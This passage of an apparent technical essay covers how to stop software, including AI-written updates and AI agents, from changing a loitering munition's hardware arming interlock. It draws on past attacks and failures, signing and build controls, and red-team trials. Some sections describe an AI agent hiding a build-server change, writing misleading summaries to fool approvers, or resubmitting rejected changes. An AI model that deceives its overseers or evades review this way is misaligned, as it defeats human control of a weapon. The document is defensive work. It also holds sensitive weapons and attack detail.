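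The mission computer needs to know whether the warhead is armed, but a request for that information would be an input to the interlock. The attachment therefore has the critical side send its status automatically over a one-way connection. It doesn't count a bus as one-way if a controller decides who may transmit, because changes to software outside the critical side can alter how the bus behaves. In the munition, a small light on the interlock's circuit could shine on a sensor on the mission computer's side, and no software could send a signal back through that link.

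The arming request breaks the rule on inputs because it comes from frequently updated software. If designers removed the wire and let the munition arm by itself at 100 meters, it would fly armed for up to an hour, and a crash on the way to the target might set it off. With the wire, the munition normally stays unarmed until it is close to a target. In the worst case, faulty software requests arming all the time, and the munition behaves as if the wire weren't there. The wire is therefore probably worth keeping, as long as designers isolate it electrically so that it can carry only the request.

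Mission settings add a little more input, because a crew that wants an active life shorter than 60 minutes has to send the interlock a number. Six bits can represent 0 to 63, so testers can try all 64 values, including the three above 60. The manual requires software to validate data from uncertified equipment down to the bit. No setting can extend the munition's active life past the fixed limit of 60 minutes.

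Targeting data is much harder to fit into these rules. The manual treats a nuclear weapon's targeting data as critical and requires software to prevent arming if a failure has corrupted the location of the target or the weapon. It exempts aircraft mission planning software from certification, on the grounds that an operator shows human intent by entering the target into the weapon system. That reasoning makes sense when a person has chosen a fixed target location before the attack.

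The loitering munition may use a camera and a trained model to find its target after launch, without anyone entering the target by hand. Under the nuclear rules, the perception software would probably count as critical, so every release would need independent verification. A conventional weapons program could accept that, but it would lose the rapid updates that made the mission computer attractive. The practical choice is to apply Attachment 2 only to the arming constraints.

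Even a perfectly separated interlock needs to be verified again from time to time. The Air Force's safety office can demand new verification of critical software that hasn't changed when many small changes to the software around it have accumulated. The same rule would be useful for a munition whose mission software changes every month.

### The same bug in two radiation machines

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, shows what can happen when designers replace a hardware interlock with software. The machine gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation of the accidents in 1993.

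An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left many of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. In two accidents in Texas, an operator corrected the treatment settings quickly, and the software missed part of the change. The machine then fired a high-power beam without the equipment that should have been in its path. One patient probably received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, compared with a typical dose of about 200.

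After the Therac-25 accidents, a physicist found the same software fault in the Therac-20. The fault had blown fuses on that machine but hadn't injured anyone, because the hardware shut the beam off. This is unusually good evidence for separate interlocks because it is close to a comparison of the same bug with and without them. The two machines differed in other ways too, but the protective circuits directly explain why the outcomes differed.

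A different bug caused the last accident. The software checked the position of a part only when a one-byte counter was not zero. One byte holds only 256 values, so the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass and the software skipped the check.

The munition's interlock could have the same kind of fault even though it is permanent hardware. Its 22-bit timer counts 1,000 ticks a second and returns to zero after 4,194 seconds, or about 70 minutes. If the chip only compares the current count with 60 minutes, the munition will become safe at minute 60 but could arm again at minute 70. The chip has to record permanently that the time has run out.

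AECL's safety analysis left out software errors, yet it put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. The Army guidance that Redington cites treats software as certain to fail. Applying that guidance would have shown immediately how much the Therac-25 depended on its program. After the accidents, AECL agreed to add an independent hardware circuit that shuts off the beam.

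### A separate chip that software could rewrite

In 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet through its entertainment system, which had a cellular connection. The system's main processor couldn't send commands directly to the network that linked the car's brakes, steering and engine, because a second chip stood between the two.

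But the main processor could install new firmware on the second chip, and the chip didn't check that the firmware had a valid signature. Miller and Valasek replaced the firmware remotely and could then send their own commands to the car. They cut power to the wheels while a journalist was driving on a highway, and showed they could disable the brakes at low speed. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

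The second chip's failure shows that separate chips can provide no real separation if software on the first can rewrite the second. It doesn't show that separation is weak in general, because the car's designers may never have intended the second chip as a safety barrier. One-time-programmable logic would have prevented the rewrite. A signature check would have helped against Miller and Valasek, who had no signing key, but not against a signed update.

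### Faults through shared power and clocks

Software can sometimes make protected hardware fail without modifying it. Modern processors save energy by adjusting their voltage and clock speed, and software can control both. If the clock runs too fast for the voltage, the circuits don't finish their work in time and produce wrong results.

In 2017, Adrian Tang, Simha Sethumadhavan and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University attacked a Nexus 6 phone using a method they called CLKSCREW. The phone's processor had a protected area that ordinary software couldn't read or change, but both ran on the same adjustable clock and power supply. Using only software outside the protected area, the researchers adjusted the clock and power supply to cause errors inside it. They extracted an encryption key and made the phone accept code that didn't have a valid signature.

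In December 2019, Kit Murdock and colleagues published a similar weakness in Intel processors, which they named Plundervolt. They lowered the processor's voltage from software, which caused wrong calculations inside a protected area called an SGX enclave. This let them recover encryption keys and cause memory errors in programs whose code had no memory bugs. Intel responded with an update that let computer makers turn off software control of the voltage.

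In both cases, the attackers already had full control of the ordinary software, as an attacker would on a compromised mission computer. A mathematical proof that the protected program was correct wouldn't have helped, because such proofs assume that the processor carries out instructions correctly. The munition's designers would be relying on the same assumption if they put the interlock in a protected area of the mission computer's processor to save a chip.

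A separate chip with its own clock and voltage regulator avoids these particular attacks. But the munition still has only one main battery, and the mission computer controls the motor. If the computer suddenly runs the motor at full power on a weak battery, the voltage could drop far enough to make the interlock's logic unreliable.

The designers can add a small second battery for the interlock or a circuit that detects low voltage and opens both switches before the logic starts to malfunction. The switches also have to stay open when power returns, because the chip may have lost its count of distance and time. A munition with a weak battery might then fail to arm over a real target, and the army would have to accept some duds in exchange for the protection.

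## Controlling who can authorize a change

Permanent logic can hold the munition's arming distance, launch consent and active life. Updates have to remain possible for the mission boundary, the list of permitted target types, the perception software and any rule that requires consent over the target. Protecting these depends on who can authorize a change and what they check first.

### From power-on to the application

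Secure boot on the mission computer starts with a root of trust in read-only memory, which checks the signature on the first program in flash memory.

To make a signature, the developer runs the new program through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long. Changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the fingerprint. The developer then uses the secret signing key to calculate a signature from the fingerprint. The munition holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't make them. The munition calculates the fingerprint of the file it has received and uses the public key to check that the signature matches that fingerprint.

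If the check succeeds, the new program runs and checks the operating system, which then checks the navigation software, the perception software and the target list. If either program skips its check, everything after it is unprotected.

The 2017 draft of NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* also requires a check during installation, before an update is fully written to permanent storage. (NIST announced the final version in *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018).) The installation check keeps bad files out, while the start-up check catches changes that reached the memory another way, such as through a technician's programming tool. The public keys need protection too, because anyone who can replace them can make the munition accept a different signer. Regenscheid's *BIOS Protection Guidelines for Servers* includes these keys in what a server must protect.

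A signature alone doesn't stop someone from installing an old version with a known flaw, because the old signature is still valid. NIST therefore calls for rollback protection. The munition can store a minimum version number and apply two conditions:

install = signature valid AND version ≥ minimum version

If version 6 fixed a dangerous fault, the army raises the minimum version to 6, and the munition then rejects version 5. But if version 8 contains an AI-written fault and the army has already raised the minimum to 8, the munition will reject version 7, which worked. The army should therefore wait to raise the minimum until it is confident in the new version, or be ready to sign the old code again as version 9. NIST also allows a person physically at the device to install an earlier version.

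NIST wants the device to be able to recover from a failed check by restoring a sound copy of its firmware, and recommends protecting that copy independently of the running version. It warns that if the device restores the version an attacker has just defeated, the attacker may defeat it again.

Unlike a server, which should usually repair itself and resume work, a weapon has to become safe first. The Department of the Air Force's nuclear software manual requires a weapon to return to a known safe state and stop all arming and launch signals if it detects an unauthorized change to running code. At start-up, the weapon must treat its programs as having failed to load until it receives confirmation, and it must report the result to the crew. The loitering munition could follow the same rules by not requesting arming after a failed check and leaving repairs to the depot.

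### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the signing key approved this exact code, and that it hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the code is safe or that a human understood it. If one AI writes an update, another reviews it and a script signs whatever passes the tests, the update carries the same kind of signature as one that people scrutinized for six months.

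An AI agent with permission to submit files for signing can use the signing process, which is much easier than forging a signature. NIST asks for signatures with a strength of at least 112 bits, so forging one with the best known attacks should take about 2¹¹² operations, or 5.2 × 10³³. At a billion billion operations per second, that would take about 160 million years.

NIST distinguishes authentic updates from authorized ones. An authentic update comes unaltered from a recognized source, usually the manufacturer. Authorization is permission to install it, usually from the device's owner. The munition could require one signature from the contractor and another from the army, so that an AI in the contractor's signing process couldn't complete an update alone. The army's signature adds very little protection, though, if its office signs everything the contractor sends.

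Signed code can disable the signature check that allowed it to run. In June 2025, the security company Binarly reported a flaw in a firmware tool written for rugged tablets. Microsoft had signed the tool, so most PCs with secure boot would run it, and an attacker with administrator access could use it to turn secure boot off. Microsoft added 14 affected files to the list of programs that secure boot blocks. A munition in a storage crate wouldn't receive an updated list until someone connected it to a computer.

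NVIDIA made a similar mistake with its own software in 2021. In February, it launched the RTX 3060, a graphics card designed to run at half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A company spokesman said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. In March, NVIDIA released a test driver that still contained internal development code, which removed the limit in some configurations. The company withdrew the driver, but users already had copies.

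The company's own driver lifted the limit by accident, so nobody had to defeat the handshake. The Department of the Air Force has two rules that address this kind of error. The first bars unused code from nuclear software. The second allows program offices to field only certified configurations, and they can prove they have done so by comparing every bit of the fielded version with the certified one. The second rule would catch a developer's test version that somebody released by mistake, but it wouldn't help if the certifiers had tested the wrong version.

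### When the build doesn't match the source

The attack on SolarWinds, a company that makes network management software, shows why reviewing source code isn't enough. Malware on the company's build server waited for a build of the Orion product to start, replaced one source file with a backdoored version, and restored the original when the build ended. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* explains that the malware also checked that the source file was the one it expected, because a failed build would have prompted the developers to investigate.

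The backdoor file had almost 4,000 lines of malicious code, according to Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate*. The attackers had apparently practiced as early as October 2019 by inserting empty code. They probably inserted the backdoor before the signing step, so SolarWinds signed the result as usual. The company estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received it, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*. The attackers then exploited a smaller group of valuable targets, including US government agencies. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

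A developer who read the source file before or after the build would have found nothing wrong. An AI agent in control of a munitions contractor's build server could hide a change in the same way.

An independent build can expose a change introduced while the software was being compiled. The Department of the Air Force wants the organization that verifies critical nuclear software to compile the program again and compare its version bit for bit with the developer's. This organization can't belong to the same company as the developer, and where it can, it gets its own tools from their original suppliers instead of copying the developer's. If the versions differ even though the source is the same, one of the builds introduced the difference.

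The comparison works only if the same source always produces the same file. A build that includes the current time, for instance, will never match. The manual therefore calls for reproducible compilation and rules out methods that translate code while the program runs. Contractors would need to plan for this early, because making an old build process reproducible can take a lot of work.

Two matching builds also don't show that the source is good. If a reviewer merges an AI's faulty change to the target list, both organizations will compile the fault. The manual's requirement for readable code is more useful here. It holds automatically generated source code to the same rules as any other code and requires that verifiers can easily understand and audit it. By that standard, a program office could reject AI-written code simply because its verifiers can't follow it.

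### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

Both builds can also match because both organizations use the same corrupted compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described this attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His compiler detected when it was compiling the login program and inserted a backdoor. It also detected when it was compiling a new version of itself and inserted the code for both behaviors, so the backdoor persisted even when the compiler's source code was clean.

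The Air Force buys compilers blind, meaning the seller doesn't know that a compiler is for a nuclear weapon, which makes it harder to target that weapon. Its safety office can also disqualify a tool or vendor because of threat information, and a program rebuilt with changed tools must be verified again. But the manual doesn't require compilers to be certified, and a blind purchase offers little protection against a compiler that is faulty for every customer or one that detects weapon code by its contents.

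David A. Wheeler, a software security researcher, developed a test called diverse double-compiling. Suppose the contractor wants to check compiler A and has its source code. An engineer compiles that source with an unrelated compiler, B. The result should behave like A, although its machine code will look different. The engineer then compiles A's source twice more, once with this new compiler and once with A itself. The two final files should be identical if A is sound and the process is reproducible, but they will differ if A has been adding something that isn't in its source.

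The test can miss a backdoor if compiler B contains a compatible one. Two compilers from unrelated companies probably don't share a backdoor, but this is less certain if the same AI model wrote parts of both. For a short program, such as one that checks targets against a list, reviewers can also translate the finished machine code back into readable instructions and compare it with the source by hand.

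### Keeping the key away from the agent

The contractor can keep the signing key on an offline device locked in a safe. An AI agent on the build network can then prepare an update and ask for a signature but can't produce one. Attackers often look for credentials on developers' networked machines. In September 2025, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud used credentials it stole this way to publish infected versions of hundreds of JavaScript packages.

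People must carry files to an offline key, and the files need protection on the way. The Air Force manual allows write-once discs. The developer must use a new disc, record everything in one session and close the disc so that nobody can add to it. The developer must then compare the disc with the original, using different software from the program that wrote it. The manual also allows rewritable drives if encryption, signatures or complex hashes would reveal tampering.

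These precautions preserve whatever file the build produced, including a bad one. They also slow releases, which gives reviewers time to object. That delay will be hard to keep, because AI can produce code much faster than people can review it, and managers will want to automate signing.

Keys can also leak. In 2022, the criminal group Lapsus$ published two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates along with their keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and other criminals used them to sign malware. NIST notes that replaceable public keys let a device recover from such a theft but also make it easier to tamper with. One compromise is to program several public keys permanently into the munition at the factory and give each one a fuse. If a signing key leaks, the army burns the fuse for the matching public key, which permanently disables that key.

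Separate keys can limit the damage from one leaked key or one badly placed agent. The munition could accept navigation updates signed with a mission key but require a safety key for changes to the target list or the rule on consent over the target. People in different organizations should hold the two keys, because anyone who controlled a signing server that held both could use both.

A perception update that mislabels vehicles can defeat the target list without changing it, so perception updates need the safety key as well as the mission key. This will slow updates that the mission computer was designed to receive often, but if they required only the mission key, an update could change which vehicles the weapon treats as targets without the safety key.

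### Five approvers and one summary

Nuclear weapons work has long required several people to approve a change. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires at least two authorized people to be present for any task on a nuclear weapon, so that nobody can tamper with it alone. Each must know the task's safety requirements and be able to promptly detect an incorrect act. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team.

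The rule covers physical work, but its requirement to detect an incorrect act applies well to software. A manager who approves a 50,000-line update without being able to read it doesn't meet that requirement. An AI reviewer wouldn't qualify as a team member either, because the rule requires individuals certified through a personnel reliability program.

Approval also has to be separate from other privileges. TianoCore's *Understanding the UEFI Secure Boot Chain* (2021) describes a rule from the Clark-Wilson model, a 1987 framework for protecting data integrity, under which an agent that can certify a program must not have the right to run it. An AI agent that writes or installs updates should likewise have no part in approving them.

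Suppose that five people vote on each change and three must approve it. An AI has written a misleading summary of a dangerous change, and each approver has a 0.2 probability of believing it. (This number is an assumption, not a measurement.) If the approvers judge independently, the probability that at least three approve is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 5.8%. If all five rely on the same summary and react to it in the same way, either all of them believe it or none do, and the probability rises to 20%. Five approvers are then no better than one.

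| Approvals needed out of five | Five independent judgments | One shared judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 20% |
| 2 | 26% | 20% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 20% |

A two-person rule can therefore be less safe than a single approver if the change goes to five people and any two can approve it. A dangerous change then passes 26% of the time, because only two of the five need to believe the summary. If two named approvers must both agree, it passes 4% of the time.

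Most organizations will fall between full independence and complete reliance on the summary. If all five rely on it for half of the changes and judge the rest independently, about 13% of dangerous changes pass. If they rely on it for nine changes in ten, 18.6% pass.

Who must approve a change can matter more than how many people must, so adding a few careful readers doesn't necessarily help. Suppose two of the five read the code itself and the other three read the summary. The three can still approve the change without the other two, so it passes 20% of the time. If the rules also require both careful readers to approve, and each still has a 0.2 probability of missing the danger, the change passes 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of the time.

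An AI agent could also keep resubmitting a rejected change with new summaries, if allowed. If each attempt has an independent 5.8% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.942¹⁰, or about 45%. A rejection should therefore stay on the record and trigger a closer look at the next version. The Department of the Air Force also prevents verifiers from telling developers how they found a problem. Applying the same restriction to an AI developer would make it harder for the agent to learn which checks to avoid.

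Several approvers can all be deceived at once if they rely on the same source of information, as a theft in February 2025 showed. Thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Several people, each with their own signing device, had to approve transfers from the affected wallet. The thieves gained control of it without stealing the signers' keys. They changed the web page that the signers used to review transactions, so that it displayed a routine transfer while the signers approved an instruction that handed over the wallet.

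The thieves in that case were people, but an AI could also target approvers, as Claude Mythos 5 did in AISI's test. Each of the munition's approvers should have a separate way to inspect the signed file. For a mission boundary, two officers could load the file into mapping programs from different suppliers and compare both maps with the written order.

### A switch that software can't turn

Some changes should require a person at the munition. NIST calls this "unambiguous physical presence", which means that the user is local and malicious software can't impersonate them. A dedicated button or a removable jumper on the circuit board can meet this requirement, but a remote console or an on-screen button that software could press can't.

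Requiring a technician to be physically present takes a lot of labor when updates are frequent. At ten minutes per munition, updating all 5,000 takes about 830 hours, so a monthly release would be full-time work for about five people. The requirement is better suited to rare changes, such as retiring a signing key. NIST cautions that it also leaves the device open to a dishonest administrator. Even an honest technician may not know what the update does.

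In 2017, attackers installed malware, later known as Triton, on the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers, from Schneider Electric's Triconex line, shut down equipment when conditions become dangerous. A physical key switch on the front of the controller sets whether it accepts new programs. Someone had left the key in the program position, so the attackers could install the malware from a workstation that engineers used to program the controllers.

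The attack was discovered because the controllers detected a mismatch between their redundant processors and shut the plant down. The safe shutdown limited the harm, although the attackers apparently hadn't intended to trigger it. The United States later attributed the malware to a Russian government research institute. Analysts found that the malware, once installed, would keep accepting commands even if someone turned the key back.

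The munition needs a switch that physically disconnects the line that lets the memory change, because a switch that only tells software whether to accept updates depends on that software. The designers also have to assume that people will forget to turn the switch back. They could require a bulky programming plug that completes the connection and prevents the munition from fitting into its launch tube, so that a crew couldn't launch it while its memory could still be changed.

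### Matching the controls to the change

The strictest controls would make routine updates impossible, so the program has to decide which changes need them. For the notional munition, a reasonable division might be:

| Change | Likely frequency | Approval | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission boundary | Every mission | Two officers with separate map displays | Loaded by the crew |
| Perception software | Monthly | Mission and safety keys, with named safety reviewers | Signed offline, then installed at the depot |
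| Permitted target types | A few times a year | Safety key, with two people who read the list itself | Signed offline, then installed at the depot |
| Consent over the target, or retiring a key | Rarely | Safety key and agreement from the contractor and the army | Programming plug at each munition |

The mission boundary has the lightest authorization controls because it changes most often and the permanent time limit restricts how far the munition can travel if the boundary is wrong. This compromise is riskier near a border or a town, so a crew's commander there may want a third person to check the map.

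Perception software is the hardest to control. A trained model may contain 100 million numbers, and nobody can read them to find out whether it will mistake a tractor for a tank. An independent build may not help either, because training the same model twice often produces slightly different numbers, so the files won't match bit for bit. Reviewers can check where the training data came from and who handled it, but they have to judge the model largely by testing it.

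## Testing whether software can still change the interlock

The munition's interlock is small enough to test far more thoroughly than its perception software. To find out whether any software can still change the interlock's contents or decisions, an evaluator lists every write path, shows that each one is closed, compares the finished device with the approved design, and then gives testers full control of the mission computer. Doing these steps out of order wastes effort, because testers could spend months attacking through the mission computer without noticing a factory connector that leads to the same chip.

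### Finding and closing the write paths

Test, maintenance and factory paths are the easiest to overlook because nobody uses them in the field. For the loitering munition, the list would include at least these:

| Path | Purpose | What the evaluator must show |
|---|---|---|
| Programming pins on the interlock chip | Loading the logic at the factory | The factory has permanently disabled the programming circuit |
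| The chip maker's test mode | Checking new chips | It no longer works, and documents explain everything it could do |
| Test connector on the circuit board | Checking soldered joints | Production boards don't have it |
| Mission setting | Shortening the active life | No value can lengthen the active life |
| Clock and reset lines | Running the chip | The mission computer controls neither |
| Module socket | Replacing the interlock at a depot | Only a person with tools can reach it |

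Two teams should draw up the list separately, one from the circuit diagrams and the other from a finished board. Comparing their lists gives a rough estimate of how many paths both have missed. Suppose one team finds 20 paths and the other finds 18, with 15 in common. The second team found 15 of the first team's 20, or 75%, so its 18 paths are probably about 75% of the total:

18 ÷ 0.75 = 24

One team has found 20 paths and the other 18, with 15 found by both, so together they have found 20 + 18 − 15 = 23. The estimated total is 20 × 18 / 15 = 24, so about one is missing. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every path is equally easy to find. Both teams will probably miss a function hidden inside a chip, so the true number may be higher.

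The design fails the first step if the chip has a function that its maker won't explain, which JOTP-051 also forbids. Redington notes that fuze review boards need to know in detail how a fuze works, so a supplier can't keep part of it secret. If a later step reveals a path that isn't on the list, the evaluator has to start again.

For the second step, each path must be absent, physically disabled or under human control. Evaluators shouldn't accept a document as proof. They can try to program sample chips with the manufacturer's own equipment, and every attempt should fail. The design fails if a path is closed only by a software setting, or if a "human-controlled" switch merely signals software to refuse updates.

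### Comparing the device with its design

Evaluators next compare the interlock chip's contents with the approved logic, bit for bit. Many protected chips block reading as well as writing, to stop competitors from copying a design. Little in an interlock needs to be secret, so its designers should choose a chip that can still be read after the factory disables writing.

The circuit board needs the same scrutiny. The only connections between the two sides should be the main battery, the arming request, the mission setting and the status light. The design fails if it has any extra wire or differs from the approved logic, even if the munition seems to work perfectly.

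Prototypes often keep programming connectors that production units lack, so testing a prototype can make the interlock seem easier or harder to change than it is in production. The Department of the Air Force requires final verification of nuclear software on hardware equivalent to the production version. Its manual also covers the software in test equipment, because a faulty tester could pass a damaged part. Testing can also cause damage. Redington recalls, from 40 years of experience, certified components that failed because of the "pass" mark somebody had put on them.

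### Verifiers who look for sabotage

The Air Force's manual has two levels of independent verification. Verifiers look for accidental defects at the basic level, and also for deliberate ones at the stricter level, called a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. Verifiers must show that the software performs its authorized functions and nothing else, and they must write their own procedures to search for sabotage.

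Under the manual, a developer can't hire a former verifier for the same program for at least three years, or for the length of the latest release cycle if that is longer. This helps keep verifiers independent by removing some of the temptation to please a future employer. Verifiers must also protect their own work from sabotage and report any suspected sabotage in the software directly to the Air Force's safety office.

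The stricter level also applies to anything that shares a memory partition or a programmable chip with a critical function. If the munition's designers used spare space on the interlock chip to monitor the battery, they would have to verify the battery monitor just as strictly, so it would be simpler to leave the space empty.

These rules cover people, organizations and tools, but two independent companies could still use the same AI model, one to write the interlock logic and the other to check it. A program office should require a different model for verification, because a flaw in a shared model could affect both the logic and the check.

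According to the manual, analysis and inspection are generally enough to show compliance, but running the software is more likely to reveal unexpected behavior, particularly in complex systems. The interlock is simple but sits inside a complex munition, so the last step is an attack on the whole device.

### Giving testers the mission computer

The testers get complete control of the mission computer. They can replace all its software, send any signal its wiring allows, read every design document and use AI agents to look for weaknesses. An instrument that records the firing capacitor's voltage replaces the detonator. A two-meter arm rotating 48 times a minute can reproduce the munition's launch acceleration of 50 meters per second squared.

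| What testers make the mission computer do | Passing result |
|---|---|
| Request arming continuously from power-up | The capacitor stays empty until the chip has measured 100 meters |
| Request arming after a launch without crew consent | The capacitor stays empty |
| Send all 64 possible mission settings | No setting extends the active life past 60 minutes |
| Run the motor at full power on a weak battery | Both switches open, and stay open when the voltage recovers |
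| Transmit on the radio at full power | The interlock's measurements and decisions don't change |
| Keep requesting arming for two hours after launch | The munition becomes safe at minute 60 and never rearms |

The motor and radio tests matter because software controls both devices, and either could disturb the interlock without sending it any data. The two-hour test would catch the timer that returns to zero after 70 minutes, which a test stopped at minute 61 would miss.

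The design fails the test if any bit of the stored logic has changed, or if the capacitor ever charges without all four arming conditions being met. A single failure is enough, however many attempts it took, because an attacker who has found a method can often repeat it.

A munition that doesn't arm over a real target is unreliable, but it hasn't failed this test. The manual likewise treats a failed arming signal as a reliability problem. A weapon's failure to return to a safe state when it should is a safety problem.

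### An attack on a flying helicopter

As part of a program called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), DARPA ran a similar test on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself. One of its computers controls the flight, and a separate mission computer handles the camera and communication with the ground.

At the start of the program, a red team (professional hackers hired to attack the aircraft) broke into the original software within an hour (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018, *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*). *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the hackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked.

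Engineers, mostly from Boeing, then rebuilt much of the software. They partitioned the mission computer and rewrote critical parts in a language that rules out common memory errors. The red team received the design documents, source code and finished programs. DARPA's *HACMS* describes six weeks of attacks, all of which failed.

The red team then got full administrator access to the partition that ran the camera, to simulate a successful break-in. It still couldn't reach the rest of the mission computer or the flight computer. In February 2017, the team repeated the experiment in flight with a pilot on board. One attack used malicious camera software to try to reroute the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace. Another used a compromised USB device to try to spread a virus through a port that, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control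 Software From Attack* (2017), is normally used to store flight data. Neither attack affected the helicopter's safe operation.

This is strong evidence that separation can contain hostile software, since the attackers knew the design and started from inside. But they controlled only one partition, whereas the munition's testers would control the entire mission computer, including any software meant to confine the rest. The helicopter's flight computer still ran a commercial operating system that nobody had formally verified, and its protection depended on the mission computer separating it from the outside world.

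The trial also left out the most important threat to the munition. Cofer and colleagues assumed that every command from an authorized user was legitimate, even one that would destroy the aircraft. They explain that there is no straightforward defense against an attacker who takes over an authorized user's identity. One of the proven properties Fisher lists in *Formal Methods at Scale* is that the vehicle would act on authenticated messages it received. Operators normally want this, but it means the vehicle would also act on a harmful command from an AI agent with valid credentials.

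The researchers also excluded radio jamming. The camera could still supply false information from inside its partition. According to Aviation Today, the camera can normally guide the helicopter by locking onto a point on the ground and calculating its coordinates. The software that receives this data checks it, but a plausible false position might pass, much as a mislabeled tractor might pass the checks in the munition.

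### What the seL4 proofs assume

The partitions on the helicopter relied on seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what each program may access. A computer-checked mathematical proof shows that its roughly 10,000 lines of C code do what their specification describes. On some processors, a second proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Another proof shows that a program can't modify data unless the system's access rules allow it.

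The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the verified code since completing the main proof in 2009. Over the same period, it found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel, including start-up code. The same organization wrote both kinds of code to a high standard, so the proof probably accounts for much of the difference.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what can still go wrong. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of low-level ARM code are correct, and they leave out about 1,200 lines that run at start-up. They also assume that no device other than the processor writes directly to memory in a harmful way. Cameras and radios often do write directly to memory, so designers need extra hardware to restrict them or have to verify the software that controls them.

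The proofs also assume that the hardware stays within its normal operating conditions and behaves as the mathematical model predicts, so they don't cover voltage attacks such as Plundervolt. They don't fully cover timing either, because one program may be able to infer another's secrets from how long operations take. Sison (2026) reports that some processors have no way to close certain timing channels. These channels could expose keys stored on the munition, but they don't let a program rewrite anything.

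The munition's permanent interlock doesn't need an operating system. But seL4 could be very useful on the mission computer, where it could keep the perception software from altering the target list or the rule on consent over the target. It wouldn't stop a signed update from replacing the list or seL4 itself.

### When an AI writes the proof

Proofs like these used to take experts years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

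The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They show that the programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, but not that the libraries give the right answers. An equivalent proof for the munition would establish that the interlock never crashes, but the munition might still arm at 50 meters.

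Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, which would take a person reading 1,600 lines a day about 450 working years to read. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that nobody has to read them all. A small program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects any that doesn't follow. A reader therefore doesn't have to trust the AI to know whether the proof is valid, which is a big advantage over an AI-written summary or review.

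People still have to trust the statement that the AI proved. For the munition's interlock, it could be quite short:

switch closed ⟹ distance ≥ 100 meters AND time since launch < 60 minutes AND arming requested

(The arrow means "implies." The consent circuit controls the other switch.) Two people could read this line and agree on what it means. If an AI instead wrote "distance ≥ limit" and let the mission computer set the limit, the checker would accept the proof even though the mission computer could set the limit to zero.

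*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) examines this problem in AI-written verified code. The weakest test of a proof is whether a checker accepts it. A stronger test is whether the proof refers to the separate specification at all, but even that doesn't catch a specification with no content, such as a rule that counts every number as valid. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) likewise argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and model. Their company sells verification services, so it has an interest in this view, but the argument is sound.

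An evaluator can test for empty specifications by adding deliberate errors to a copy of the interlock logic. If the evaluator changes 100 meters to 50, for example, the proof should fail. If the checker still accepts it, the specification never constrained the distance. The evaluator can test the other conditions the same way in an afternoon.

The software that a proof relies on needs checking too. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes tested a verified version of a compression program and found a memory error in the runtime of Lean, the language the proof was written in. The proof didn't cover the runtime, which is the supporting code a program needs to run. One way to shrink this gap is to prove properties of the final machine code, as Anthropic did. Leip (2026) points out in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that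 this removes the need to trust the compiler. For the interlock chip, the equivalent would be a proof about the final list of gates and connections, instead of about the description the designers wrote.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes two checks that evaluators of an interlock should also require. After AI agents wrote a proof of the theorem, a separate tool confirmed that the statement they had proved matched the version in Lean's standard mathematical library. The proof also used only Lean's three standard axioms, so the agents hadn't added a convenient assumption. For an interlock, people should write the statement to be proved before any AI starts on the proof, and the AI should have no means of changing it.

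No proof covers the accelerometer, so a wrong calibration value could still make a perfectly proved interlock arm too early.

### Three million attempts

Suppose each attack on the interlock has the same probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent. The probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably consistent with n failures, set this equal to 5%:

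(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If n independent attempts to change the interlock all fail, then with 95% confidence the true success rate is no higher than about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

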